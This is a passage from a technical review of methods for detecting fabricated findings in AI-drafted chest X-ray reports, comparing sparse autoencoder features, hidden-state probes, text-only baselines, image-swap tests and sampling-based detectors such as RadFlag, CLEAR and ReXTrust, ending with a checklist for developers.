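The hidden state for the word "effusion" contains information about that word whether or not the X-ray shows any fluid, so MAIRA-2's pleural effusion feature will probably be active for both real and invented effusions. The feature's name doesn't show this, because GPT-4o named the features from text alone. One of the dictionary's two atelectasis features is described as "mentions and descriptions of atelectasis". A clinician who saw "pleural effusion feature: active" next to a statement could mistake it for confirmation from the image when the feature was only responding to the draft.

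*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) describes a feature in Gemma-2-9B that depends on wording. The feature identified English sentences containing "living room" with an AUROC of 0.99. Translating the sentences into French lowered the AUROC to 0.64, and the feature did not respond to the French phrase at all. Radiologists can also describe one finding in several ways, so a feature that responds to "pleural effusion" might not respond to "blunting of the costophrenic angle", a common sign of a small effusion.

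Automatic descriptions of features can also be wrong. Another feature distinguished places in Italy from places elsewhere with an AUROC of 0.989, but its description was "names of researchers and scientific authors". The wrong description doesn't affect a classifier that uses the feature, but it would mislead anyone who relied on it as an explanation.

### Checking a statement against image features

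The other way to build a detector is to compare the draft with features from the image. For "there is a left pleural effusion", the system would run the X-ray through an image encoder and an SAE, look for an active feature that matches the finding, and flag the statement if there is none. It would flag "no pneumothorax" if a pneumothorax feature is active.

This method would require no fabrication labels and would also work on drafts from a closed product. Unlike with a plain probe, a clinician could see which image features were active and look at other X-rays that activate them strongly.

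Some evidence suggests that the image encoder captures the information a detector would need. *NoLan* (2026) found that when LLaVA-1.5 hallucinated objects in everyday images, its image encoder could still predict with high accuracy whether those objects were present. In medical imaging, *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning* (2026) found that ten features could recover up to 87.8% of an encoder's performance on downstream tasks.

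Abdulaal and colleagues also tested two features more directly, one for pacemakers and one for enlarged hearts. They changed the strength of each feature and used an image generator to turn the edited vector back into an X-ray. The pacemaker or enlargement appeared or disappeared accordingly. Both are large and obvious on an X-ray, so a small pneumothorax would be a harder test.

Feature names can be too broad for checking individual findings. *MedSAE* (2025) split the output of MedCLIP, another medical image model, into features and had MedGemma name them. The most accurate name, with a detection accuracy of 0.82, described severe pulmonary edema together with air trapping and other abnormalities. Two of the other top names described a normal chest X-ray, with accuracies of 0.72 and 0.70. An edema feature with such a broad description would be hard to match to a single statement, and a "normal"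 feature cannot show which finding is absent.

If the dictionary has no feature for rib fractures, the system will flag every true statement that a rib is fractured and pass every false denial of a fracture. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) found similar gaps when they trained four types of SAE on artificial hidden states generated from 3,200 known features, some much more common than others. All four explained 71% of the variation, but three of them, including the Matryoshka type, recovered only 7–9% of the known features, and the fourth, a TopK SAE, recovered 43%. Nearly all the recovered features were common ones. Real hidden states may be easier to separate, but if the pattern holds, rare findings, some of them urgent, are the most likely to be missing from the dictionary.

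A larger dictionary does not necessarily solve this. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) found that larger SAEs may learn narrower combinations of concepts instead of the concepts that smaller SAEs lack. One feature for effusion might become separate features for small left effusions, large right effusions and effusions with atelectasis. A system that checked only one of these would flag many true statements as fabricated. *Glyph* (2026), which applies SAEs to clinical data, notes that standard TopK SAEs tend to produce only fine-grained features. SAE-Rad's RadFact F1 was 33.8 with 49,152 features, 32.2 with twice as many and 29.5 with half as many. Grouping related features would help, but someone would have to check the groups.

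An active feature may also respond to something that accompanies the finding. Linear probes for pneumothorax partly detected chest drains, and a feature named from reports could have the same problem, because reports on patients with drains mention both the drain and the pneumothorax. A vector that summarizes the whole image also may not preserve a finding's side or exact size.

### Features compared with plain probes

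Most of the general evidence suggests that features do not detect more fabrications. If they did, they could be worth using even if the explanations are imperfect.

Kantamneni and colleagues compared probes on SAE features with ordinary methods, including logistic regression and small neural networks, on 113 text classification datasets. They expected SAE features to help most when labels were few, unbalanced or noisy, all of which are common in radiology. But adding SAE probes to the available methods gave no average improvement under any of these conditions, and the SAE probes beat the alternatives on only 2.2% of datasets. They also often did worse when the test text differed from the training text.

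This study also suggests caution about RAGLens. When Kantamneni and colleagues let the SAE probes use every token while ordinary probes used only the last one, the SAE probes' win rate rose to 19.6%, but it fell to 8.7% once the ordinary probes had a good way to combine tokens. The main RAGLens comparison doesn't include an ordinary probe that combines tokens this way. On RAGTruth, one of the two datasets in that comparison, the ordinary probes in *Grounding Probes* did about as well as RAGLens. The two studies used different models and training sets, but their results show no clear advantage for SAE features.

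Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind found that plain linear probes recognized harmful requests in unfamiliar forms with an AUROC above 0.999. A single SAE feature could not fit the training data. About 20 features could, but they did distinctly worse than the linear probe on the unfamiliar requests. The team had expected features to do better, reasoning that a small set of meaningful features would be less likely to pick up accidental patterns. A linear probe trained on hidden states rebuilt by the SAE had an AUROC about 0.04 to 0.05 lower on the unfamiliar requests than one trained on the originals, so the SAE had discarded useful information.

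Xiong and colleagues similarly found that RAGLens worked better with the encoder's values from before the step that sets most of them to zero. That step makes an explanation short enough to read, so there may be a trade-off between accuracy and clarity.

Other comparisons point the same way, though some are less direct:

- *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* (2025) tested whether a model's hidden states reveal if a question is answerable. The best features had an accuracy of about 0.8, compared with 0.9 for linear probes. On new datasets the results were mixed, and a few features matched the probes.
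- *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) reports an F1 of 0.998 for a linear classifier on everyday images and 0.897 for the best combination of SAE features. The two methods did not receive the same amount of supervision, so the gap is probably not all due to the SAE.
- *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) found that both linear probes and SAEs fail on new combinations of familiar concepts. A radiology equivalent might be a common finding in an unusual location.

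Korznikov and colleagues raise a more basic doubt about the features' names. They trained SAEs in which some components stayed at or near their random starting values. These SAEs scored 0.87 on automatic interpretability and 0.69 on classification with a few features, compared with 0.90 and 0.72 for fully trained SAEs. A high interpretability score, like those of the best MAIRA-2 features, therefore does not show that the SAE has found a concept the model uses.

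Features have been more useful for finding problems in the training data. Smith and colleagues noticed that one of the best features for separating harmful from harmless requests seemed to respond to question marks. Only the harmless set contained questions, so they cleaned the data before training their probes. The same check would help with ReXTrust, which may partly rely on the word "no". If a feature for negation ranked near the top of a classifier trained on the same labels, developers would know to test positive and negative statements separately.

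Finding out what a detector responds to may not require a sparse autoencoder (SAE). Kantamneni and colleagues found an SAE feature that separated human-written from AI-written text mainly by responding to punctuation. They then ran an ordinary probe over 2.8 million tokens of other text and found that it also scored highest on punctuation.

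## Testing whether a detector responds to the image

A detector for clinical reports could also depend on punctuation, wording or the order of the findings, and its AUROC would not show this. If fabricated and supported statements differ in their text, a detector can separate them without using the X-ray.

In *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025) found that a rule based only on the type of task scored about as well as published detectors on RAGTruth, a collection of answers written from supplied documents. RAGTruth combines three tasks, and turning structured data into prose produces far more hallucinations than the other two. For Llama-2-7B, the rate was 86% on that task and 46–52% on the others. Flagging every answer to that task and nothing else gave an AUROC of 0.712, while three published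 detectors that use the model's internals scored between 0.704 and 0.746. On single tasks, the strongest of them, ReDeEP, scored only 0.40 to 0.64.

Pooling does not always inflate results this much. The probe in *Grounding Probes* had an AUROC of 0.894 on all of RAGTruth and 0.859 when averaged over the tasks. But radiology test sets also mix groups with different fabrication rates, such as normal and abnormal X-rays, so it is worth checking the AUROC within each group there too.

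### Word position as a detector

*Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models*, a Princeton University study from October 2026, tested seven detectors on captions that six vision-language models wrote for 5,000 everyday photographs. A word-matching program marked any object mentioned in a caption but missing from the photograph's annotations. The researchers compared the detectors with a baseline that uses only the position of the object's name in the caption. The AUROCs below are averages over the six models.

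| Detector | What raises the score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| NLL | The word had a low probability | 0.703 |
| Entropy | The model spread its probability over many words | 0.719 |
| CL | The word's hidden state is unlike those of the image patches | 0.732 |
| IC | The image patches' hidden states do not predict the word | 0.762 |
| GLSim | The word's hidden state is unlike those of the prompt and the best-matching patches | 0.795 |
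| PAS | The model pays more attention to earlier caption words | 0.812 |
| SVAR | The model pays less attention to the image | 0.813 |
| Word position | The word comes later in the caption | 0.797 |
| Word position divided by caption length | The word comes later in the caption | 0.805 |

The position baseline works because models tend to mention large, obvious objects first and small objects, which are harder to recognize, later. Objects already in the caption may also lead a model to add others that usually accompany them.

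On both versions of the older LLaVA-1.5, position divided by caption length had a higher AUROC than any of the seven detectors. On the newer Qwen3-VL, InternVL2 and Gemma 4, the best detector beat it by 0.03 to 0.08.

### Removing sentences and blanking the image

A similar AUROC does not prove that a detector uses position, so the Princeton researchers tested this by editing the captions. For each object mentioned in the fifth sentence or later, they deleted all the preceding sentences and recalculated the score. This moves the object earlier but also removes the content of those sentences, so in a second version they replaced the sentences with filler of similar length, such as "The overall composition of the image is quite balanced."

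Suppose deleting the sentences lowers a detector's score by 1.0 and replacing them lowers it by 0.3. The remaining 0.7, or 70% of the drop, comes from position. On LLaVA-1.5-13B, position accounted for about 20% of the drop for CL, 67% for GLSim, 93% for SVAR and 98% for PAS. IC's score did not change because it uses only the hidden states of the image.

The results for SVAR and PAS follow partly from their formulas. PAS adds up the attention on earlier caption words, and there are more of these late in a caption. SVAR adds up the attention on the image, and that attention tends to shrink as the caption grows. Dependence on position was weaker in the newer models.

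In the blank-image test, the researchers kept each caption and its labels but gave the model a plain gray image instead of the photograph. A detector that uses the image should then do no better than chance. On LLaVA-1.5-13B, NLL, entropy and IC fell to chance or below, and CL and GLSim ended just above it. SVAR and PAS barely changed, so they were still detecting hallucinations in captions of photographs the model could not see. Results varied by model, however, and SVAR did lose performance on Qwen3-VL and Gemma 4.

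The gray image also helps sort hallucinations by cause. A hallucination is language-based if the model still predicts the same object with a gray image, and image-sensitive if it doesn't. On language-based hallucinations in LLaVA-1.5-13B's captions, all five white-box methods beat the two gray-box methods, NLL and entropy, by 0.12 to 0.24 in AUPRC. On image-sensitive ones, the gray-box methods matched the best white-box method and beat some of the others by up to 0.11. Access to internals helped least when the model had misread the picture, which is the kind of error a radiologist would most need help with.

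Finally, the researchers asked the models to describe the smallest or least obvious objects first. This moved hallucinations to earlier positions, and the detection performance of SVAR and PAS dropped to near chance on LLaVA-1.5-13B. The drop was smaller on the three newer models.

These results are a reason for caution about probes on radiology reports, but they don't prove that such probes fail. The seven detectors are fixed formulas, not trained on labelled hallucinations, and the study covered only objects in everyday photographs. A trained probe could learn to use better information. For LLaVA-1.5-13B, a logistic regression trained on position and all seven scores reached an AUPRC of 0.71, compared with 0.51 for position alone, so the scores contain information beyond position. But a trained probe could also learn to use position, especially in reports, where radiologists often describe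 the lungs, heart and bones in a fixed order.

### Baselines for reports

Polarity, meaning whether a statement asserts a finding ("effusion") or denies it ("no effusion"), is another text pattern that could help a detector. It is probably more important than position in radiology, because the usual labelling rules are stricter with assertions than with denials.

Suppose a test set has 1,000 statements:

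| | Fabricated | Supported | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asserts a finding | 240 | 160 | 400 |
| Denies a finding | 60 | 540 | 600 |
| Total | 300 | 700 | 1,000 |

Suppose a detector gives every assertion a score of 1 and every denial a score of 0. There are 300 × 700 = 210,000 ways to pair a fabricated statement with a supported one. The fabricated statement scores higher when it is an assertion and the supported one is a denial, which happens in 240 × 540 = 129,600 pairs. The scores tie when both are assertions or both are denials, which happens in 240 × 160 + 60 × 540 = 70,800 pairs. Each tie counts as half, so the AUROC is (129,600 + 35,400) / 210,000 = 0.79.

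This is close to the 0.80 that RadFlag achieved in a real comparison, even though the detector has not used the X-ray. It would flag 80% of the fabrications with a precision of 60%, but only by flagging every abnormality in every draft, so a radiologist could not use the flags to work out which effusions are real.

Adding the finding's name makes the baseline stronger. Suppose 150 of the 200 assertions about effusions are fabricated, as are 90 of the 200 assertions about other findings. Scoring each statement by its group's fabrication rate (75%, 45% or 10%) raises the AUROC to 0.81. In practice, developers should calculate these rates from the training statements. A detector could plausibly learn this shortcut for common findings, since the models in *HalluCXR* fabricated them most often.

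In *HalluCXR*, the length of a model's response predicted, with an AUROC of up to 0.908, whether it contained a hallucination. A longer response contains more claims, so it has more chances to be wrong. Length is therefore an essential baseline for detectors that score whole reports, but it is less clear how much it would help with single statements.

These baselines show what a detector could achieve from the text alone. Developers can find out what a detector adds beyond the text by calculating its AUROC separately for assertions and denials. The polarity detector scores exactly 0.5 in each group. Developers can also compare only statements about the same finding, such as real and invented effusions.

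Hardy and colleagues did not compare ReXTrust with a text-only or blank-image baseline, so its AUROC of 0.875 does not show how much the detector depends on the X-ray. Results from SAPLMA, an older probe meant to detect false statements, give some reason for concern. Its accuracy fell to chance when the test sentences were negated, according to earlier work cited by Dubanowska and colleagues.

A similar problem affects tests of the vision-language models themselves. *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues, 2026) tested several systems on 2,548 yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays. One system, a version of MedGemma-27B that received only the text of the question, answered 55.3% correctly, outscoring two systems that received the X-ray. Because it said yes to almost every question, it scored 91.8% on a group of questions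 where the finding was always present, higher than every multimodal system that used the image.

### Blank and swapped X-rays

The blank-image test also works on reports. Developers give the drafting model a gray image and the finished draft, collect the hidden states for each statement and score them with the existing probe. If the AUROC hardly changes, the probe was not using much information from the X-ray.

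A drop in the probe's performance is harder to interpret, because a gray image may produce hidden states unlike any in the probe's training data. Training a second probe on the gray-image states avoids this problem and measures how well the labels can be predicted from the text alone. Even this second probe may benefit indirectly from the X-ray, because the model generated the draft from it. For example, a correct mention of a chest tube makes a later mention of a pneumothorax more plausible.

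Blank images can also push a model toward one answer. When Lotfinia and colleagues showed their systems random noise or a photograph of a cat, the three multimodal systems that normally used the image answered no whenever they answered a question about a finding. Of their originally correct answers, 25–41% stayed correct, but only because the right answer was no.

Their main test avoids this by substituting another patient's X-ray. In one version, the new X-ray has the same label for the finding in question, so the answer should stay the same. In the other, it has the opposite label, so the answer should change. The table shows how many initially correct answers changed.

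| System | Same label | Opposite label | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Med-7B | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0 |
| Mistral-Small-4-119B | 13.6% | 15.0% | 1.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 25.7% | 48.4% | 22.7 |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 23.9% | 53.5% | 29.6 |
| Gemma-4-26B | 22.3% | 53.6% | 30.9 |
| RAD-DINO (image-only classifier) | 17.7% | 59.5% | 41.8 |

The difference for Gemma-4-26B is slightly off because it did not answer every question. When the image was swapped, Mistral's answers changed almost as often if the finding stayed the same as if it changed. A test with only one kind of swap could have made Mistral appear to use the image. Even the systems that used the image kept about half of their correct answers when the new X-ray made the opposite answer correct.

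The results also varied by finding. The four systems that used the image changed 67–92% of their correct answers about pneumonia and consolidation after an opposite-label swap, but three of the four changed only 2–6% of their correct answers about atelectasis. A detector's performance could vary by finding in the same way, and an average would not show it.

To apply this test to a probe, developers would keep the draft and replace only the X-ray. If the draft correctly states that there is a left pleural effusion, the probe's score for that statement should rise when the new X-ray shows no effusion and stay low when it shows a similar one. The swap to a similar effusion is essential because much of the draft will not match the new patient, and the probe might respond to this general mismatch. Developers could also check whether the probe uses the right part of the image by covering the effusion,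 then covering an area of the same size elsewhere, and comparing the scores.

The replacement image affects how convincing a swap test is. Zafar, Murali and colleagues (2026), in *Do Medical Vision Language Models Actually See?*, replaced images with similar-looking ones that had a different recorded answer. Accuracy dropped by at most 6.5 percentage points on medical questions, compared with 48–61 points on general ones. This suggests the models made little use of medical images. However, the new image's recorded answer may be to a different question, so the right answer to the original question might not have changed. Lotfinia and colleagues' swaps are more convincing because they match or reverse the label for the finding itself.

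### Correct information behind a wrong answer

These tests could show that a probe ignores the image, but a better probe would help only if the hidden states contain visual information that the written text does not reflect. In *MedProb* (September 2026), Nourbakhsh, Yang and Rios provide evidence that hidden states can contain such information. They gave vision-language models multiple-choice questions about medical images. They then took the hidden state of the last input token, before the model wrote anything, and trained a logistic regression on up to 1,000 labelled examples to predict the correct option from it.

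In one example, the model described a lobulated mass with a bluish color, concluded that it was a cartilaginous tumor and answered yes. The probe predicted the correct answer, which was no. Across three benchmarks, Llama-3.2-11B-Vision's written answers were correct 65.9% of the time, compared with 81.6% for the probe.

The probe had seen labelled answers and the model had not, so part of this gap could come from learning which answers are common. Nourbakhsh and colleagues checked this by retraining the probe with blank images and with images from other questions:

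| Model and benchmark | Written answers | Probe, real image | Probe, blank image | Probe, wrong image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-11B-Vision, SLAKE | 69.9% | 82.4% | 67.2% | 66.5% |
| Llama-3.2-11B-Vision, VQA-RAD | 68.1% | 76.0% | 68.4% | 65.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, SLAKE | 76.6% | 84.1% | 67.7% | 65.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, VQA-RAD | 69.6% | 75.3% | 68.4% | 69.1% |

The real image added 6 to 18 percentage points, so the probe did use visual information. But on VQA-RAD, a probe given a blank image did about as well as the model's written answers did with the real image. Without the blank-image control, the whole gap between the probe and the written answers might have looked like hidden visual knowledge.

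A fairer comparison also trains the model on the labels. Nourbakhsh and colleagues fine-tuned two models on each benchmark's full training set and then trained probes on 1,000 of the same examples. On average, the probes still did better on SLAKE (84.7% against 79.5%) and VQA-RAD (70.3% against 59.5%), but not on PathVQA.

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing and Mitigating Object Hallucination*, found a similar gap with everyday photographs. They covered an object with a black patch and asked the model whether it was there. Probes trained on normal photographs were right about 95% of the time, even at the last layer, while the model's own answers were right 81% of the time. The model often answered yes when its hidden states indicated that the object was missing.

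This is encouraging for fabrication detectors, but answering the medical questions differs from writing a report. Each question had a few fixed answers, and most had only two. A report has no list of options, and its statements depend on what the model has already written. The results also show only that a probe can extract the information, not that the model uses it when it writes.

### Transfer to new settings

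A probe that has learned a shortcut may fail when the text changes. In the polarity example, suppose another hospital's drafts include 100 denials instead of 600, but the fabrication rates for assertions and for denials are unchanged. The polarity detector's AUROC would fall from 0.79 to 0.66.

Such drops can be large in text-only models. When Dubanowska and colleagues trained detectors on RAGTruth and tested them on SQuAD, a question-answering dataset, the AUROCs were between 0.48 and 0.55. Changing only the prompt may reduce performance less. In *HACK* (2025), linear probes trained with one type of prompt lost less than 5% when tested with another. These probes targeted hallucinations in which the model knew the right answer, so the result may not extend to errors in reading an image. The prompt that put small objects first also shows that changing the order of the text can matter a great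 deal.

There is less evidence about transfer for clinical reports. Hardy and colleagues tested ReXTrust on one drafting model and one dataset, and Lawal and colleagues retrained it for endoscopy, so neither study tested transfer. Zou and colleagues evaluated detection on two report collections from different hospitals, MIMIC-CXR and IU-Xray. To test transfer between two such collections, developers would have to train the probe and choose its layer using only one of them.

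The way the drafting models use X-rays may be more stable. Lotfinia and colleagues repeated their swaps on CheXpert, a dataset from another hospital, and each system behaved as it had before, whether it used the image, ignored it or changed its answers inconsistently. However, Gemma-4-26B's answers followed the image more often on standing X-rays taken from behind than on X-rays taken from the front, which are common for patients too ill to stand. A hospital with more bedside X-rays could therefore see different results from the same system.

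A new version of the drafting model will probably need a new probe. *Grounding Probes* reports that each probe works with one model, one layer and one level of numerical precision, and predicts that a probe would not transfer to another model. Collecting new hidden states took less than an hour per model in that study. In radiology, the larger task would probably be labelling new drafts, because a new model may make different errors.

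Even within one hospital, developers have to make every choice, including the cutoff for flagging, using patients who are not in the final test. Confidence intervals also have to account for the grouping of questions by patient. Lotfinia and colleagues resampled patients with replacement 1,000 times, keeping all the questions about each patient together, and recalculated the results each time.

### A checklist for developers

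1. Separate training and test data by patient, and resample patients when calculating confidence intervals.
2. Compare the detector with baselines that use only a statement's position, polarity, finding and length, and with a classifier trained on its words.
3. Report results separately for assertions and denials, and for each common finding.
4. Delete or replace the earlier sentences in a draft and check whether the scores for later statements change.
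5. Replace the X-ray with a blank image, and test both the original probe and one retrained on the blank-image states.
6. Swap in X-rays from other patients, some with the finding and some without it.
7. Test the detector without retraining on another hospital, model version, prompt and type of imaging.

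## Comparing internal detectors with methods that need no access

A hospital that buys a closed drafting product can't run a probe because it doesn't have the model's weights. It may still be able to request several drafts of the same report and compare them, or alter the X-ray and check whether the draft changes. These methods need fewer labels than a probe, but they take more computing time and can miss errors that the model makes consistently.

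### Asking for more drafts

Zhang and colleagues built RadFlag on the assumption that a model is less consistent when it is wrong. The drafting model first writes a report at a low temperature, where it almost always chooses the most probable token. It then writes ten more at a higher temperature, which adds randomness. GPT-4 counts how many of the ten support each sentence in the first report. For the drafting model MedVersa, RadFlag flags any sentence supported by fewer than six, so it would flag "there is a small left pleural effusion" if only three of the extra reports supported it.

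The researchers used 300 labelled reports to choose this cutoff, aiming to keep false alarms to at most 5% of all sentences. On 208 other reports, RadFlag flagged 201 sentences, and 147 of them were fabricated according to the labels. That is a precision of 73%, compared with 37% for flagging sentences at random. But RadFlag caught only 28% of the fabricated sentences. Lowering the false-alarm limit to 2% raised precision to 82% and reduced the share caught to 16%.

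The results also depend on the subject of the sentence:

| Subject | Fabricated sentences caught | Precision of the flags |
|---|---|---|
| Tubes and other devices | 54 of 141 (38%) | 54 of 63 (86%) |
| Heart and mediastinum | 34 of 134 (25%) | 34 of 48 (71%) |
| Lungs | 24 of 123 (20%) | 24 of 39 (62%) |
| Pleura | 9 of 72 (13%) | 9 of 16 (56%) |
| Bones | 7 of 11 (64%) | 7 of 7 (100%) |
| Other | 19 of 41 (46%) | 19 of 28 (68%) |

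RadFlag missed most of the fabrications in the pleura category, which includes effusions and pneumothoraces and so contains some of the most urgent findings. (The published table of these counts has two column headings swapped. Its totals match the main results only when the headings are switched back.)

RadFlag can also flag whole reports. The 57 MedVersa reports with at least two flagged sentences contained an average of 4.2 hallucinations, compared with 1.9 in the 151 accepted reports. The gap was smaller for a second model, RaDialog (3.6 compared with 2.7). Report length could explain part of these gaps, because longer reports have more sentences that can be wrong and more that RadFlag can flag. Accepted reports still contain hallucinations, so they also need careful review.

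### Measuring disagreement in meaning

Token probabilities are a cheaper sign of uncertainty, but they mix up doubt about wording with doubt about facts. A model may hesitate between "enlarged heart" and "cardiomegaly" even when it is sure of the finding. Semantic entropy avoids this by grouping sampled answers that mean the same thing and measuring how widely the answers spread across the groups:

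semantic entropy = −(*p*₁ log *p*₁ + *p*₂ log *p*₂ + …)

Here *p*₁ is the share of answers in the first group, and so on. Ten answers split into groups of five, three and two have an entropy of 1.03. The entropy is 0 if all ten have the same meaning and 2.30 if all ten have different meanings. Some versions weight the answers by their probability instead of counting them.

*Vision-amplified semantic entropy* (VASE) also samples answers for slightly altered copies of the image. *VIHD* (2026) describes a related method for medical questions. It masks part of the visual input for half of the samples and combines the two sets of answers.

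According to *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026), semantic entropy can detect only a subset of hallucinations, called confabulations. These are errors that tend to vary between samples. Researchers have trained probes to predict semantic entropy from the hidden states of a single answer, which avoids repeated sampling but requires the model's weights.

Full reports are harder to group by meaning, because two drafts may share most of their claims but put them in a different order. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Consistency-Based Uncertainty Quantification for Factuality in Radiology Report Generation*, compare a draft with ten others using existing radiology metrics. A report's uncertainty is 1 minus its average GREEN score against the other drafts. Discarding the 20% of RaDialog reports with the highest uncertainty raised the average GREEN score by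 10%. This test is somewhat circular, since it uses GREEN both to measure uncertainty and to evaluate the remaining reports. The uncertainty also correlated with another metric, RadCliQ, but less strongly than with GREEN (0.41 against 0.53, ignoring the sign).

To measure the uncertainty of a single sentence, Wang and colleagues use RadGraph to extract its medical terms and calculate the share missing from each of the other drafts. "Small left pleural effusion" has four terms. If another draft places the effusion on the right, three of the four still match, so the uncertainty from that draft is only 0.25. If that draft also contains "the left lung is clear", all four terms match and the uncertainty is 0. The method is therefore likely to miss findings on the wrong side.

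The most uncertain sentence in a RaDialog report was the least accurate 82.9% of the time. The least uncertain sentence was the most accurate only 59.1% of the time, which suggests that the model repeats some false statements across drafts. In reports on patients with a pneumothorax, the correlation between uncertainty and GREEN nearly disappeared (−0.08).

### Hiding the evidence

Two methods from 2026 use a local version of the blank-image test. They hide the part of the X-ray that a statement refers to, run the drafting model again and check whether the statement still appears. If the model still reports a left effusion with the left lung base hidden, it probably did not base that finding on the image.

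Zhou, Zou and colleagues (2026) introduced the earlier method, CoEV, in *Hallucination Detection and Correction in Medical VLMs via Counter-Evidence Verification*. It needs no training and covers the image region for each claim with black pixels. A claim passes only if it is factually correct and disappears when its region is covered, so CoEV counts a true claim as hallucinated if the model still makes it with the region covered. The researchers do not explain how the method judges correctness without a reference report. CoEV also cannot check statements that a finding is absent, because it extracts only positive findings. On MIMIC-CXR, its AUROC was between 0.57 and 0.64 for four drafting models. It beat the best rival by 0.01 to 0.03 each time, but neither method would be much use to a radiologist.

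Zou and colleagues' later method, CLEAR, also covers denials and normal findings. It uses MAIRA-2 to find the region for each statement, blurs that region and has the drafting model generate a new report. It then measures how closely any statement in the new report matches the original statement. A separate image-text model scores how well the original statement fits the X-ray before and after blurring. A small classifier combines these measurements into a risk score.

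VASE was usually the strongest rival on MIMIC-CXR:

| Drafting model | AUROC, VASE | AUROC, CLEAR | AUPRC, VASE | AUPRC, CLEAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma-4B | 0.766 | 0.798 | 0.851 | 0.902 |
| LLaVA-Med | 0.743 | 0.791 | 0.905 | 0.948 |
| Lingshu-7B | 0.652 | 0.750 | 0.882 | 0.879 |
| Qwen-7B | 0.625 | 0.684 | 0.820 | 0.854 |

The AUPRC figures overstate performance because most of the statements in this test were probably hallucinated. For Lingshu-7B, a score based on average token probability ranked statements worse than guessing (AUROC 0.41) but still had an AUPRC of 0.72. The AUROC gains, which range from 0.03 to 0.10, are a better measure of improvement.

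It is also unclear how much of CLEAR's performance comes from hiding the evidence. The classifier receives several facts about a statement's wording, including its polarity (whether it asserts a finding), which alone can be a strong predictor under the usual labelling rules. Changing the blur radius from 5 to 20, or replacing the blur with a mask or noise, hardly affected the AUROC on MIMIC-CXR. Zou and colleagues regard this as a sign of robustness, but it could also mean that the blurred region matters little. Testing a version with no blurring would help settle the question.

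CLEAR is weak on negative or normal statements, which made up 80% of its false alarms and 87% of the hallucinations it missed. A statement such as "No pneumothorax" describes the whole edge of both lungs, so there is no single region to hide. However, these statements are also very common in reports, so their large share of the errors may partly reflect how often they appear. The researchers do not give their share of the test set.

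### Nine methods on endoscopy images

The broadest comparison in a medical setting is the June 2026 endoscopy benchmark by Lawal and colleagues. Each of its 366 test images comes with the same 12 questions, for a total of 4,392. Five vision-language models answered them, and nine detectors scored the answers. ReXTrust was the only white-box method. The table shows AUROCs:

| Detector | MedGemma-4B | LLaVA-Med-7B | LLaVA-v1.6-7B | MedGemma-27B | Lingshu-32B |
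|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Written output only* | | | | | |
| RadFlag | 0.37 | 0.47 | 0.46 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| SelfCheckGPT | 0.50 | 0.76 | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.43 |
| *Token probabilities* | | | | | |
| Average improbability | 0.52 | 0.49 | 0.56 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Highest improbability | 0.59 | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| Average entropy | 0.52 | 0.44 | 0.56 | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Highest entropy | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.55 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
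| Semantic entropy | 0.39 | 0.45 | 0.49 | 0.58 | 0.53 |
| VASE | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.48 | 0.58 | 0.50 |
| *Hidden states* | | | | | |
| ReXTrust | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.91 |

SelfCheckGPT uses a language model to check whether sampled answers contradict the main answer. "Improbability" is the negative logarithm of a token's probability, and the "highest" versions use only the least probable token in the answer.

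ReXTrust had the highest AUROC on every model. Its lead over the best rival ranged from 9.5 to 33.5 points on a 100-point scale and averaged 19.5. In one respect this understates the advantage, because the best rival differed between models and a developer would not know in advance which to choose.

Some of the AUROCs are well below 0.5, which means the detector tended to rank answers in the wrong order. On MedGemma-4B, reversing RadFlag's scores would give an AUROC of 0.63, higher than any method except ReXTrust. Developers would need labelled answers from that model to discover this. A few labels could therefore make a large difference to the competing methods also.

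### Confident confabulation

A model can give the same wrong answer nearly every time. In one example, Lingshu-32B answered "colon" for an image of the cecum in eight of ten samples and "cecum" in the other two. SelfCheckGPT gave the wrong answer a risk score of 0.105 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the error looked safe. The semantic entropy was also low, at 0.50. This mistake is fairly harmless, but a model could repeat an invented polyp just as consistently.

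Lawal and colleagues call a hallucination a confident confabulation when at least 80% of samples agree. These accounted for 20.4% of hallucinations from Lingshu-32B, 15.3% from MedGemma-4B and 11.6% from MedGemma-27B. Token probabilities can also miss these hallucinations, since a model that keeps choosing "colon" usually gives it a high probability.

A probe has a better chance of detecting confident confabulations because it can be trained on confident answers labeled as wrong. The benchmark doesn't score ReXTrust separately on these cases, but we can calculate a minimum for Lingshu-32B. If ReXTrust had ranked every confident confabulation below every correct answer and made no other mistakes, its AUROC would have been 0.796. Its actual AUROC was 0.914, so it must have ranked a confident confabulation above a correct answer at least 58% of the time.

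Confident confabulation does not explain all of the competing methods' failures. It accounted for 8.9% of hallucinations across all five models, and almost all of these cases came from the three models above. The two LLaVA models must have had very few, yet RadFlag and semantic entropy did no better than guessing on those models. Unsuitable temperature settings may be part of the reason. Lawal and colleagues sampled every model at a temperature of 1.0, whereas Zhang and colleagues chose 0.5 for MedVersa and 5.0 for RaDialog after examining sample reports. Short answers also give these methods little to compare, and Lingshu-32B's answers averaged three words.

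### What gave ReXTrust its lead

Lawal and colleagues attribute ReXTrust's 19.5-point lead to hidden states, but for each model they also trained it on up to 2,400 labelled answers from the same dataset. The eight methods they compared it with used no labels. GREEN produced both the training and test labels, so ReXTrust could also learn to predict GREEN's systematic mistakes.

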